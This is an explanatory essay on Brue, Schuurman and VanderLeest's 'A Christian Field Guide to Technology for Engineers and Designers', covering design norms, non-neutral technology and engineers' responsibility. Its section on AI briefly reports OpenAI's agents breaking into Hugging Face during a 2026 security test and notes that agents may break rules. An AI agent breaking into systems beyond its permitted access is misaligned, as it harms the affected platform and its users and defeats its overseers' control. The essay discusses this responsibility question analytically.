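# "A Christian Field Guide to Technology for Engineers and Designers" by Brue, Schuurman and VanderLeest

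## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*A Christian Field Guide to Technology for Engineers and Designers* is a book about how Christian belief should shape the things engineers make. Its authors, Ethan Brue, Derek Schuurman and Steven VanderLeest, have all worked as engineers in industry and taught at Christian universities in North America. IVP Academic, an imprint of the evangelical publisher InterVarsity Press, published the 240-page paperback in April 2022. The book is for Christians who study or work in engineering, computer science, architecture and related fields. Introducing an extract in *Christian Scholar's Review*, Schuurman explained that they chose these readers because many books consider the use of technology from a faith perspective, but very few address the people who design it.

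The idea for the book came up during the 2015–16 academic year, according to its companion website at Calvin University. Schuurman was then a visiting professor at Dordt University in Iowa, where Brue teaches engineering. They invited VanderLeest, whom they knew from conferences of Christian engineers, and the three agreed on the project at Dordt in March 2016. Schuurman now teaches computer science at Calvin, in Michigan. VanderLeest taught engineering there before returning to industry, and he was at Boeing by February 2023, according to the Reintegrate Podcast's *Engineering for Shalom* (2023).

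The conferences influenced the book's contents as well as its origin. VanderLeest helped to organize the first one in 1992. In *Twenty-Five Years of Christian Engineering* (2017), he surveyed 111 of their papers and found biblical principles, design norms and calling among the main themes. The book covers all three and makes a specialist discussion readable for students.

The authors wrote the opening chapter together and divided the other nine.

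| Chapter | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dreams Take Flight | All three | Why people invent |
| 2. A Survey of Technology and the Biblical Story | Brue | Technology in the Bible's account of the world |
| 3. Field Responsibility | VanderLeest | Why technology is not neutral, and what designers answer for |
| 4. Faithful Design Guides | VanderLeest | Norms for design |
| 5. Beyond Engineering Ethics | Schuurman | Professional ethics and its limits |
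| 6. Modern Towers of Babel | Schuurman | Sin, and technology as an idol |
| 7. Moving Forward by Looking Back | Brue | The early electric car |
| 8. Technology and the Future | Schuurman | Optimism, pessimism and Christian hope |
| 9. Must We Leave Our Neural Nets to Follow Him? | VanderLeest | Technical work as a calling |
| 10. Letters to a Young Engineer | Schuurman | Fictional letters about dilemmas at work |

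### From the biblical story to a purpose for engineering

The book draws on the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that descends from John Calvin. Its Dutch wing holds that faith bears on every field of work, including engineering. This view rests on the cultural mandate, a reading of the first two chapters of Genesis. In those chapters, God tells the first humans to fill the earth and rule over it, and places them in a garden to work it and care for it. Reformed writers take these verses as a standing command to look after creation and develop its possibilities, which includes making tools.

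They set the command inside a longer story. God makes a good world (creation). Human disobedience then distorts it, along with everything people make (the fall). Christ begins to restore it (redemption), and the story ends with a renewed world, which the Book of Revelation pictures as a city, the new Jerusalem (new creation). An engineer who accepts this story has reason to see technology as part of the good world God made, and also to expect every piece of it to be distorted in some way.

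Chapter 1 asks why people invent. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the astronomer who headed the Smithsonian Institution, had $70,000, most of it public money, and an engine of more than fifty horsepower. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac River in front of reporters. A little over a week after the final crash, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, with twelve horsepower and less than $1,000 of their own money. Brue and colleagues suggest that running a bicycle shop helped the brothers see the problem differently. New cyclists fail at turning, slowing down and stopping, and the Wrights likewise concentrated on controlling an aircraft once it was in the air. They tested gliders and practised on them before attempting powered flight.

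The authors care most about the Wright brothers' motive. They list three common explanations of invention: that toolmaking is an evolved survival skill, that technological progress is inevitable and carries engineers along, and that consumer demand drives invention. They write that the makers of the Kitty Hawk airplane and the first great cathedral were "driven by delight in creating something new and beautiful and noble", rather than by survival or greed.

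That is a lot to conclude from the Wrights' example. The book says Langley dreamed of flight too, so the dream cannot explain why one machine flew and the other sank. The Wrights' work on control explains it better. Brue, Schuurman and VanderLeest also concede that most new technology now comes from large companies, and in this chapter they never really answer the claim that progress is inevitable. Delight in making things evidently needs direction from somewhere else. A few pages later the book describes a more troubling dreamer, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, whose obsession with space travel led him to work on the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany.

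The authors see that direction as religious. People imagine something better before they build it, and what they imagine reflects what they value. The authors believe that people's deepest longing is for the new creation. A secular engineer could accept the argument up to this last claim, which rests on Christian belief and which the stories of inventors cannot prove. The authors conclude from it that technology should aim to help people be more fully human in their relationships with one another and with God.

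Brue explains this goal in chapter 2. In a review for *The ISCAST Journal*, Vivienne Smith (2025) quotes Brue's summary of the mandate, which is to "fill, rule over, care for and keep the creation". Engineers obey it by making culture and helping all of creation to flourish. The fall is evident when people idolize technology and look to it for the hope and comfort that only God can give. Redemption lets engineers help bring what Brue calls "beauty, hope or healing to a broken world".

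The engineer who blogs as Notes from the Fallen (2024) quotes the most exact version of the purpose, that engineering should "enable all creatures to freely honor, serve and depend on each other". This standard is demanding because it includes creatures who will never be customers. It gives little help when serving one creature harms another. The design norms in chapter 4 are meant to address those conflicts. They are principles, such as justice and stewardship, that a design should satisfy in addition to its technical requirements.

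### Why a tool is never only a tool

Chapter 3 connects this purpose to design. If technology were neutral, an engineer's faith could guide how she treated colleagues and customers without having any bearing on the product. VanderLeest therefore argues that the product itself can be judged morally.

VanderLeest begins with Robert Moses, the official who built much of New York's road and park system between the 1920s and the 1970s, and with the charge that Moses built racist bridges. Kayt Frisch's review for the website In All Things, *How is Your Technology Use Shaping You Today?* (2022), quotes the lesson he draws, that design decisions "can have political, racial and moral biases, which may not be obvious". This claim, called non-neutrality, is that artifacts carry their designers' values and make some actions easier than others. Designers work towards goals that rank some results above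 others, and this ranking shapes the object, which then helps some users and hinders others. Over time, people also adjust how they think and work to suit their tools.

VanderLeest had been arguing for years with engineering students about the usual reply, that guns don't kill people, people do. His paper *Exposing the Values of Technology through the Liberal Arts* (2003) contains an early form of the chapter's case. In it he disputes the philosopher Joseph Pitt's view that tools by themselves do nothing. VanderLeest argues that the slogan offers a false choice, because the person and the gun act together and the killing would be much harder without the gun. Students also point out that a tool has no will. He agrees, and places the responsibility on those who designed, made and distributed the tool.

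The students' best point is that the same hammer can drive nails or break heads. VanderLeest responds by asking how likely the design makes each use. He developed this idea in *The Built-in Bias of Technology* (2004), where he argues that a shoe can drive a nail, but anyone with a hammer nearby will use the hammer, and that the range of likely uses shows an object's bias. In the *Field Guide*, he applies the same idea to computers, which have no moral agency but still "bear the biases and embed the values of the designer".

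Part of this dispute is about words. VanderLeest reports the philosopher Carl Mitcham's observation that "use" can mean either what a thing is for or the act of using it. A thing looks biased in the first sense and neutral in the second. But the practical conclusion holds in both senses, because designing is also a human act, and even someone who thinks that only human acts have moral value can judge it.

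VanderLeest illustrates responsibility with the walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and IBM's dealings with Nazi Germany. In 1981, two of the hotel's suspended walkways fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people, after a change to the hanger rods had doubled the load on a critical connection. IBM's punched-card machines sorted and counted records, and the Nazis used them to make the extermination of Jews more efficient. According to Smith, VanderLeest concludes that the engineers behind such decisions should answer for the consequences, whether or not they intended them.

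Both cases are better evidence that people are responsible for the technology they make than that technology is not neutral. Everyone wanted the walkways to hold, so even a firm believer in neutral tools would blame the engineers for their failure. The IBM machines worked, but the company was wrong to overlook what its customer was doing, even if a general-purpose card sorter contains no Nazi values.

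The rule about rooftop railings is a better guide to how far responsibility extends. Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a railing around the roof, so that nobody falls off and brings the guilt of bloodshed on the household. People walked on the flat roofs of ancient Israel, so a builder could foresee the accident. The reviewer for The Gospel Coalition Canada points out that the law required a short railing, not a cage. The builder must guard against an ordinary fall, but a guest who climbs over the railing is responsible for what follows.

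### The disputed bridges

The story of Robert Moses's overpasses is supposed to show that objects can embody values, but historians have disputed it for decades. The political theorist Langdon Winner made it famous in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner wrote that Moses had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built low, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, so that twelve-foot buses could not use his parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, would then have trouble reaching his park at Jones Beach. Winner took his account of Moses's motive from Robert Caro's 1974 biography.

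In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges reexamined the evidence for the bridge story. Caro's account of the motive rested on two interviews, one with a Moses engineer and one with a regional planner who spoke almost half a century after the event. Joerges knew of no earlier source. He added that American parkways excluded buses and commercial vehicles almost everywhere, so Moses could hardly have admitted them whatever the height of the bridges, and that visitors could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. Joerges thought the story was wrong, though he also called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a structural racist.

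Later measurements weaken the defence that Moses only did what everyone did. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) reports that Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, and found the clearances on Moses's parkway substantially lower. The measurements don't establish his motive. The ban on buses doesn't clear him either, since an official who wanted to keep buses out for good might well have wanted both the rule and the low bridges. A discriminatory motive is plausible but unproven on the present evidence.

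Joerges also noticed that the story changes as writers retell it, and it changes in reviews of the book too. The reviewer in Reformed Journal (2023) recalls bridges in New York City that divided neighborhoods along racial lines, which is a different charge from keeping buses off a parkway. Winner also changed the story. In his preface to the 2020 edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, he puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a separate road that Moses built alongside the parkways.

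The argument that technology is not neutral doesn't need the Moses example, provided it drops the idea that a designer must deliberately build a value into a structure. In the same preface, Winner says that the bridges can prompt a search for other examples, whatever one thinks of them, and his original essay already included examples in which nobody intended harm. Buses, sidewalks and plumbing shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly because designers had neglected their needs. The mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s, cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage rose. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Scholars who studied the case concluded that the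 inventors had not intended to concentrate the industry.

Chapter 3 also has an example of this kind. Paul Verhoef's Christian Courier review (2023) mentions digital imaging that still shows white skin better than darker skin by default, a remnant of an older bias. This result can persist even if nobody today intends it.

Without a single planner like Robert Moses, blame is allocated differently. In a 2003 paper, VanderLeest attributed a product's bias to a whole social system of designers, managers, distributors, buyers and users. That is surely more accurate than blaming one planner, but it makes any single engineer's share of responsibility harder to judge. The parapet suggests a workable limit, with designers responsible for the harms that a careful person in their position could have foreseen.

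Verhoef gave the book to two engineers, each with more than twenty years in the field, and both disliked how often it returns to "bias". A hammer suits nails and a screwdriver suits screws. To them this showed the pleasure of specialized design, which they felt the book missed. But VanderLeest had recommended the word in 2003 because he expected students to accept it more readily than "value-laden". In *Bias in Technology* (2004) he also allowed for the engineers' point, holding that some trade-offs belong to the created order and do not come from sin. The word "bias" alone does not distinguish the hammer's kind from the camera's.

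VanderLeest closes chapter 3 by asking engineers to practise discernment and to design "for shalom", the biblical idea of peace in which people and creation flourish together.

### Technical work as a calling

An engineer who accepts all this responsibility might reasonably wonder whether to find another job. Some Christians may also wonder because they rank preaching and missionary work above everything else. The Gospel Coalition Canada's reviewer describes a friend who had worked as an engineer at Toyota and Cisco and asked himself whhe was designing fishing boats when he should have been fishing for men. The title of chapter 9 plays on the same Gospel scene, in which fishermen leave their nets to follow Jesus.

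VanderLeest answers that they can stay. The Bible is full of technology, from fishing nets to city gates, and he does not regard technology as the root of the trouble. Technical skills are useful to missionaries, and engineers can live out their faith among colleagues at the office. They love their neighbors by solving human problems humanely. Video calls keep people in touch, and a telescope can deepen someone's enjoyment of God. He also defends design for its own sake, as a way to fulfil the cultural mandate, comparable to composing music or writing poetry. This last argument depends most on chapter 2, because without the mandate, engineering would be worth a Christian's time only for its results or for the chance to evangelize.

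Jacob Shatzer, a theologian who reviewed the book in Christian Scholar's Review, thought this encouragement in chapter 9 glossed over difficulties raised earlier in the book. He saw "a tension at best, if not an inconsistency in emphasis" between the chapter and Schuurman's chapters on ethics and idolatry. Frisch took from the same chapter the advice to be as wary as eager when loving God with technology, so VanderLeest has not dropped the warnings altogether.

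The two positions are compatible in principle, because engineering can be a legitimate calling even when a particular engineering job is not. Von Braun's career, discussed in chapter 1, shows the difference. But readers who want to know whether their own job is a legitimate calling will get more help from the chapters on norms and ethics than from this one. Shatzer partly withdrew the complaint, reasoning that Christians need discernment here anyway.

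His broader criticism, which other reviewers shared, was that the book does not quite read as one book. He thought the history of the electric car read like a separate paper dropped into the middle. Frisch found a "lack of cohesion" across chapters that nearly stand alone, though she thought this useful for a teacher or engineer who wants a single topic. The reviewer at Notes from the Fallen found the book repetitive and wished it had gone further into the hard cases.

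## What are the nine design norms, and how are they applied?

Chapter 4 of the *Field Guide* gives engineers nine norms for judging a design: analytical, cultural, clarity, social, stewardship, harmony, justice, caring and faithfulness. VanderLeest wrote the chapter, but most of the list goes back to the Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd (d. 1977). *Responsible Technology*, an influential 1986 book, had already turned Dooyeweerd's philosophy into advice for engineers.

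### From fifteen aspects to nine norms

Dooyeweerd held that people can consider anything in fifteen distinct ways, which he called modal aspects. These are number, space, movement, physical force, life, feeling, analysis, the forming of culture, language, social life, economy, beauty, justice, love and faith. A bridge, for example, has a length, carries a load, costs money, looks handsome or ugly, and serves some neighborhoods better than others. In Dooyeweerd's view, no aspect fully explains another, so an engineer who has shown that the bridge is strong and cheap has not yet shown that it is fair.

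Each aspect has its own laws, and people can break only some of them. People often break the laws of justice by treating one another unfairly, but they cannot break the laws of arithmetic. An engineer who adds two loads wrongly breaks a norm of the analytical aspect, which concerns reasoning, but the actual total stays the same. Dooyeweerd's followers call an aspect normative if people are free to go against its laws. The design norms come from the later aspects because a norm makes sense only where someone could do otherwise. dooy.info's *Normativity* treats every aspect from the analytical onwards as normative. The analytical is the seventh of the fifteen aspects, so nine are normative.

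It isn't fully settled which aspects have norms. The nine norms leave out the aspects of life and feeling, but Andrew Basden, who compiles the website, lists good and bad functioning for these too, with starvation and insensitivity among the bad kinds. The omission matters little to designers, because a product that poisons people fails the caring norm anyway.

Basden also connects the norms with shalom. He says that norms hold even when people ignore them, and that neglecting any one of them puts the flourishing of the whole at risk. This would be hard to disprove, because he allows that the consequences sometimes don't appear and estimates that the full effects of good or bad faith take decades or centuries.

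The political scientist Stephen Monsma edited *Responsible Technology*, whose chapter on responsible technology has a section called "A Structure of Normative Principles". The Dutch philosopher Egbert Schuurman co-wrote the book and later endorsed the *Field Guide*. He is a different person from Derek Schuurman, who co-wrote the *Field Guide*.

Sources disagree about how many norms the 1986 book contained. Foster, Foster and Frisch (2024), in *Queries for the Design Norms*, count eight and write that the *Field Guide* added a ninth. VanderLeest (2008), in *Wider and Deeper Norms for Technology Design*, likewise ties the 1986 norms to the top eight of Dooyeweerd's aspects. Adelaide Mei's article in Calvin's student newspaper, *Design norms aim to shape students into thinking Christian engineers* (2022), gives the number as seven. But Mei's list omits justice, which Vander Werff (2024), in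 *Applying the Normative Design Approach to Civil Engineering*, names among the aspects that the 1986 book brought into engineering. Eight is better supported. The top eight aspects begin with the forming of culture, so the norm that the *Field Guide* added must be the analytical one.

In the 2008 paper, VanderLeest argued that some virtues that affect design had no obvious place on the inherited list, and that the 1986 book had not explicitly linked its norms to the Bible. He proposed a wider set of guides and made a first attempt at the biblical links. The *Field Guide* seems to have taken up the biblical links more than the wider set. Shatzer found chapter 4 as firmly rooted in Scripture as chapter 3, but all nine norms still match Dooyeweerd's aspects one for one. They do not include humility, which VanderLeest had proposed as a norm in *Justice and Humility in Technology Design* (2006).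 He suggested there that a humble design would allow for human error by giving more weight to reliability and user feedback.

Calvin University's *Summary of “Design Norms” for Technology* describes eight of the norms, some under different names, and gives sample questions for each. It omits the analytical norm, so that row of the table follows Basden's account of the analytical aspect, which treats telling things apart as good functioning and conflating them as bad.

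| Norm | Dooyeweerd's aspect | Demand on a design | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Analytical | Distinguish things that differ | Have the designers treated different users or problems as if they were the same? |
| Cultural | Formative (the shaping of culture) | Improve a culture without needless disruption | Does it relieve burdens and preserve what is good? |
| Clarity | Lingual | Let users understand the product and see its dangers | Does it perform as advertised? |
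| Social | Social | Foster good relationships | Does it displace real human relationships? |
| Stewardship | Economic | Use resources frugally and with care | Does the design consider the product's whole life cycle? |
| Harmony | Aesthetic | Fit form to function, and please the user | Is it easy to grasp and delightful to use? |
| Justice | Juridical | Correct injustice and avoid causing it | Could people easily use it for unjust purposes? |
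| Caring | Ethical | Help people serve one another and let other creatures flourish | Who might it harm? |
| Faithfulness | Faith | Be safe and reliable, and leave people's trust in God intact | Can users depend on it, and does it distract them from God? |

Two of the aspects have misleading names. "Economic" refers more to frugality than to profit, and Smith reports that the book calls for frugal but not stingy use of resources. "Ethical" means self-giving love, so justice has a separate row.

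Faithfulness requires that a technology be reliable and that people not depend on it too much. These requirements can conflict, because a phone that never fails may lead its owner to depend on it too much.

An older version, Calvin University's *Summary of Design Norms for Technology*, has only seven norms and omits the analytical and social norms without explanation. It most likely follows the way Calvin had long taught the norms. *Using Design Norms To Teach Engineering Ethics* (Ermer and VanderLeest, 2002) had named cultural appropriateness, transparency, stewardship, integrity, justice and caring, and Mei still described seven norms in Calvin's program in 2022. The current version, based on a table that Schuurman and VanderLeest published in 2026, restores the social norm. This is an improvement because the older version had no question about whether a product displaces human relationships,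 and designers of phones and apps need that question more than most. The analytical norm is easier to leave out, since engineers already try to think clearly.

### Justice and the crash-test dummy

VanderLeest illustrates justice with the example of cars, saying that biased design leaves women 17 percent more likely than men to die in a crash. Frisch cites this example and takes it as evidence that justice requires more than meeting legal and ethical obligations.

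The bias begins with the body that engineers treat as the norm. According to Gendered Innovations' *Inclusive Crash Test Dummies*, this has long been a man of five feet nine inches and 171 pounds, and men of that build suffer the fewest injuries in crashes. Treating one kind of driver as representative of all drivers is both unjust and an analytical mistake.

The 17 percent figure is out of date. Noh, Atwood and colleagues (2022), in *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts*, traced it to a 2013 study by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, where they also work. That study covered vehicles from model years 1960 to 2011, 78 percent of which had no air bags. Noh and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer cars. They used crashes in which the driver or front passenger died and both had the same seat belt use and air bags to estimate how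 much a person's sex changed the risk of death.

Women's risk of death was 18.3 percent higher than men's in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, and 6.3 percent higher in those from 2010 to 2020. For model years from 2015 onwards, the estimate was 2.9 percent higher, with a margin of nearly ten points either way, so it is unclear from these data whether any gap remains.

The report came out four months after the *Field Guide*, so VanderLeest could not have used it. When the US government announced plans for a more lifelike female dummy, Fortune (2025) still repeated the old figure and also reported that women are 73 percent more likely to be injured in a head-on crash.

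The newer data support the book's argument. Women's bodies did not change between the 1960s and the 2010s, but manufacturers fitted better belts and air bags, and regulators brought female dummies into their tests. If better design narrowed the gap, design was at least part of the cause, although the data cannot show how much the dummies contributed.

Design for the female body is only part of the problem. Streetsblog USA (2021) reported on research that found the choice of vehicle matters more to whether men and women survive. Vehicle choice cannot explain the gap that Noh and colleagues measured, since they compared people in the same car, but it does affect how many women die. In his 2006 paper, VanderLeest wrote that justice requires designers to consider everyone with a stake in a design. For car safety, that includes the person in the smaller vehicle and the older and heavier drivers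 whom Gendered Innovations lists among those at greater risk.

### The electric car and the idea of play

Chapter 7 examines a whole technology, the electric car. Brue asks why early electric cars lost to gasoline cars, then uses the norms to imagine a better electric vehicle. Smith reports that Brue gives many reasons for the failure but stresses a cultural value he calls automobility, "the desire to escape ordinary life whenever and wherever a person wanted". On this view, buyers wanted that freedom and the electric car could not offer it.

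Other researchers blame infrastructure. The NESS (2021), a science blog, describes a study that concluded electricity was still too scarce and expensive. A gasoline seller needed only a tank and a hand pump, and could set up far from any power line. The researchers estimated that the electric car might have won if the American grid had been twenty years further along.

The two explanations overlap, because drivers who want to go anywhere need to be able to refuel along the way. But if a better grid could have saved the electric car without any change in what buyers wanted, culture alone was not decisive. Brue's history is still useful to designers, who can do little about the grid but can ask which desires a new car is meant to serve.

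Calvin's questions show how broad such an inquiry can be. Stewardship covers the whole life of the battery, including whether anyone can repair or recycle it. The cultural norm concerns the choice between large and small scale, and between central and local control, for charging as well as for the car. Under justice, a designer might ask what happens to people who have nowhere to plug in. Automobility makes stewardship harder because drivers who want to be able to go anywhere at any time will want a large battery but seldom use its full capacity.

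Brue also suggests that "play", or the aesthetic side of life, might guide attentive design. Shatzer doubted that a company, let alone a society, could agree enough on what good play looks like for it to serve as a guide. His objection is persuasive against using play to measure progress, but it has less force against a single design team. Calvin's questions under harmony include whether a product is imaginative, playful and pleasing to use, and a team can test a prototype with users without first agreeing on a theory of the good life.

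### Why professional codes are not enough

In chapter 5, Schuurman relates the book's approach to the ethics that engineers already learn. He describes rule-based (deontological) ethics, which judges actions by whether they follow duties, and gives the US National Society of Professional Engineers' code as an example. Consequentialism judges actions by their results. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, aims for the greatest total well-being. Virtue ethics focuses on the character of the person who acts.

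The book holds that rules, outcomes and character each have limits as guides when engineers use one without the others, as The Gospel Coalition Canada's reviewer notes. In crash testing, for example, an engineer who follows only rules may stop once the car passes the required test. One who counts only total injuries might accept a design that protects most people but puts small women at greater risk. A kind, honest engineer may never think to ask whose body the dummy represents.

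Schuurman concludes that for a Christian, professional ethics are "necessary but not sufficient". Ethical codes deserve respect, but they are mostly meant to prevent harm, and he believes God also calls engineers to be "agents of renewal".

Many secular engineers would agree that a code is only a minimum. Schuurman adds a duty to renew the world, which, unlike complying with a code, can never be finished. In daily work, engineers will still have to use codes and norms to make most decisions, and the call to renewal mainly gives them a reason to do more than the law requires.

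### When norms conflict

Few designs can satisfy every norm at once. Bob Trube writes in his blog review that Brue, Schuurman and VanderLeest recognize these trade-offs and look to theologically informed creativity to deal with them. Smith adds that VanderLeest asks readers to use discernment and seek God's guidance.

Samuel Stonehouse, who graduated from Calvin in mechanical engineering in 2022, told Mei that students were not taught "what happens when design norms conflict", for example when the less caring option is cheaper. Mark Michmerhuizen, who teaches electrical engineering there, compared the norms to a toolbox, which does not by itself make anyone a carpenter. That is fair, but a carpenter's tools don't conflict with each other as design norms can.

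Ermer and VanderLeest had offered a more definite method in 2002, which was to include the norms in a decision matrix alongside technical criteria such as cost. Engineers often use such a matrix to compare designs. They weight each criterion, score every design on each one, and add up each design's weighted scores.

Suppose a team is choosing between two water pumps. The first scores 9 for cost and 3 for ease of repair, which is a matter of stewardship. The second scores 5 for cost and 8 for repair. If cost carries 70 percent of the weight and repair 30 percent, the first pump wins by 7.2 to 5.9. With equal weights, the second wins by 6.5 to 6. The matrix is valuable because it makes the team state its priorities openly, but the moral decision lies in the weights, which the team has to choose for itself.

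Adding up scores also seems inconsistent with Dooyeweerd's view that no aspect reduces to another. If he is right, it is hard to see how a point of beauty could make up for a point of injustice. Isaac Timmer, a chemical engineering student at Calvin, gave Mei the example of e-cigarettes. They are compact, attractive and fairly efficient, and he thought they met just about every norm except caring for other people. In a weighted total, their high scores on other norms could outweigh the harm to users. Timmer's judgment makes more sense if every design must meet a minimum standard of caring.

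The book's method would be stronger if designers used the matrix to compare only designs that meet all such minimums. Some conflicts would remain, and secular researchers have not found a formula for resolving those either. A chapter abstract from Delft Design for Values notes that several methods for handling conflicts between values produce no single best solution, and recommends combining methods.

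### Who can use the norms?

Most of the norms do not require Christian belief. Gayle Ermer, who chaired Calvin's engineering department, said that they come from a Christian understanding of people's role in the world but are not only for Christian engineers. The Gospel Coalition Canada's reviewer thought that almost every culture shares some of the norms, and that the Christian versions go further.

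Secular designers have reached similar conclusions. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe how to account for human values throughout the design process by combining conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. The empirical part is worth borrowing, since a designer who wants to know whether a product is just should ask the people it affects.

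The half of faithfulness that concerns trust in God depends more heavily on the book's philosophy and faith. So does confidence that the list of norms is complete, because it rests on Dooyeweerd's division of reality. In 2008, VanderLeest himself gave a reason to doubt that the list is complete when he found virtues that did not fit.

Foster and colleagues, who include the reviewer Kayt Frisch, wanted to make the norms easier to apply. They argued that earlier authors had explained the norms and given examples, but nobody had fully explored a systematic way of using them. The 2002 matrix was at least a start. Foster and colleagues modeled their approach on the Quaker practice of queries, which are open questions for self-examination. They wrote queries for the norms and then surveyed engineers about how the queries might help them evaluate a recent design.

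They also compared the norms with the standards of ABET, which accredits engineering programs and requires graduates to consider factors including cultural, social, environmental and economic ones. This gives a secular department a practical reason to try the queries. Questions can reveal a problem that a matrix would miss, but engineers must still decide what to do about it. Asking engineers about finished work is also a fairly easy test of the queries. A harder test would be to give them to some teams before they began, and see whether their designs were different from other teams' designs.

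Vander Werff, a civil engineer who has taught the subject for many years, reexamines the norms for civil engineering. They developed around what Vander Werff calls "gadget development", mechanical and electrical work in which engineers build prototypes. Civil engineers work largely to codes and specifications, and attempts to apply the norms to infrastructure have often felt inadequate. Vander Werff attributes this to a lack of attention rather than to the framework itself.

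Road design supports this view. Foster and colleagues point out that a road's features can encourage drivers to speed or to slow down and watch for pedestrians, and can make cycling more or less attractive. A code may set many of the road's dimensions, but engineers and the officials who hire them still decide much about whom the road will serve.

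## What does the book say about automation and AI?

The *Field Guide* has no chapter on artificial intelligence. One title in IVP Academic's table of contents mentions neural nets, the layered programs behind most modern AI, but it belongs to chapter 9, which is about technical work as a calling. Smith, Shatzer and Frisch each go through the book chapter by chapter, and none reports a discussion of AI itself.

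The book mentions automation in passing. In chapter 1, Brue and colleagues compare reactions to driverless cars today with the similar astonishment, delight and perhaps fear of people who saw their first horseless carriage around 1900. They add that people seem "inevitably" to take new technologies into their daily lives, but soon afterwards they say that everyone has to evaluate a new technology and choose whether to adopt it. These two remarks don't fit together well, and only the second is much use to someone deciding about a driverless car.

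The book's coverage of automation and AI is thin, even though Schuurman is interested in the subject and has a doctorate in robotics and computer vision. While he was working on the book, he gave an interview to the Purpose Nation podcast, published in August 2019, in which he explained how AI systems learn. He said he worried about robots that look after children and old people, about autonomous weapons and about the loss of jobs. The book probably keeps to principles that apply to any technology because many of its readers will design pumps or bridges.

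### Machines that learn

In chapter 3, VanderLeest makes the book's most useful remark for thinking about AI, that computers have no moral agency but "bear the biases" of their designers. A bank that unfairly refuses someone a loan therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that a computer made the decision.

Machine learning makes the remark about bias harder to apply. In the interview, Schuurman asked how anyone would tell a computer what a cup is, when cups come in many colors, sizes and shapes and only some have handles. Engineers collect as many pictures of cups as they can and, instead of specifying the features that best distinguish a cup, let the system adjust itself until it finds them. If most of the pictures come from American kitchens, the system may fail to recognize a Japanese tea bowl, even though no designer intended this.

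The designers still chose the pictures and decided that the system was ready, so they remain responsible. But a trained system also reflects the habits of everyone whose data went into it, so "the values of the designer" is too narrow a description of what shapes it. Schuurman also admitted that engineers cannot always predict how an AI system will respond to new inputs. This makes the railing rule in Deuteronomy harder to apply to AI, because the rule concerns a fall that any builder could foresee.

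The railing rule is even harder to apply to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. VanderLeest holds engineers responsible for unintended consequences, but the maker of an agent may know that it will sometimes break rules without knowing which rule or when. The railing rule does not settle whether such general knowledge is enough for blame, or how to divide the blame between the company that trained the agent, the business that deployed it and the user who gave it the task. Schuurman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked who is responsible when an autonomous vehicle crashes. He linked the question to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. But the trolley problem is about the right choice beforehand, so it does not settle who is responsible for a crash afterwards. Responsibility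 for what agents do is also at issue in a recent lawsuit, which is not the authors' own example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. California sued OpenAI, blaming inadequate safeguards and calling the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

### Technology as an idol

Chapter 6, "Modern Towers of Babel", takes its title from the Genesis story of people who build a tower to reach the heavens and make a name for themselves. In it, Schuurman mainly criticizes technicism, the trust that technological progress will solve all human problems and bring health and prosperity. Smith quotes him as saying that technicism treats creation as "something to be manipulated for power and control". In the Bible, an idol is a made thing that people trust in place of God, and Schuurman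 thinks technology can become one.

Trube describes technicism a little differently, as the belief that all human problems have technical solutions. Someone can hold this mistaken belief without worshipping anything. For example, a company that sees loneliness as a shortage of conversation may build a chatbot that fills its users' evenings but leaves them with no more friends. It is easier to show that someone has made this mistake than that they have committed idolatry, and engineers of any religion or none have reason to avoid it.

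Schuurman's articles on AI give more literal examples of idolatry. In 2019 he described Way of the Future, a religious group that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to promote a "Godhead" based on AI. Few people go that far, but Schuurman also cited a book whose subtitle promises that the internet and technology will end ignorance, disease, poverty, hunger and war. His 2025 Christianity Today article, *AI Won't Get Us to Heaven*, cites the investor Marc Andreessen's prediction that every child would have an infinitely patient and compassionate AI tutor.

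These promises are extravagant. Hope in a technology is technicism when no failure would shake it, or when we expect a machine to replace something that only people or God can give. Hoping for a good tutoring program doesn't have to be either. An engineer who tests whether her program helps children to read, and drops it if it doesn't, is treating it as a tool.

Shatzer reports that chapter 6 also covers how technology shapes its users, including through nudges they don't notice. He does not connect these nudges with algorithms, though a feed that chooses what people see next would be an obvious example. This part of the chapter supports holding designers responsible, because users can hardly resist an influence they don't notice.

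### Optimism, pessimism and the human heart

In chapter 8, Schuurman rejects both optimistic and pessimistic views of the future. His example of optimism is transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. He illustrates pessimism with science fiction in which technology is the root of society's troubles. He says that optimists will grasp at solutions that fall short, as idols do, and that pessimism "misdiagnoses the problem, one that begins with the human heart". The Gospel Coalition Canada's reviewer calls the book's alternative "hopeful realism".

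This is a good argument against the optimists. If people do harm because they are selfish, longer lives and sharper minds will give selfish people more time and more power. A transhumanist could answer that technology will one day change people's desires too. In his 2019 article, Schuurman quotes David Pearce, a co-founder of the transhumanist organization Humanity+, who wants to rewrite the human genetic code and believes that only technology can end suffering. To rebut this answer, Schuurman needs the Christian claim that sin is more than a biological fault. Someone who does not share that belief may doubt that gene editing will make people kind, but cannot rule it out for his reason.

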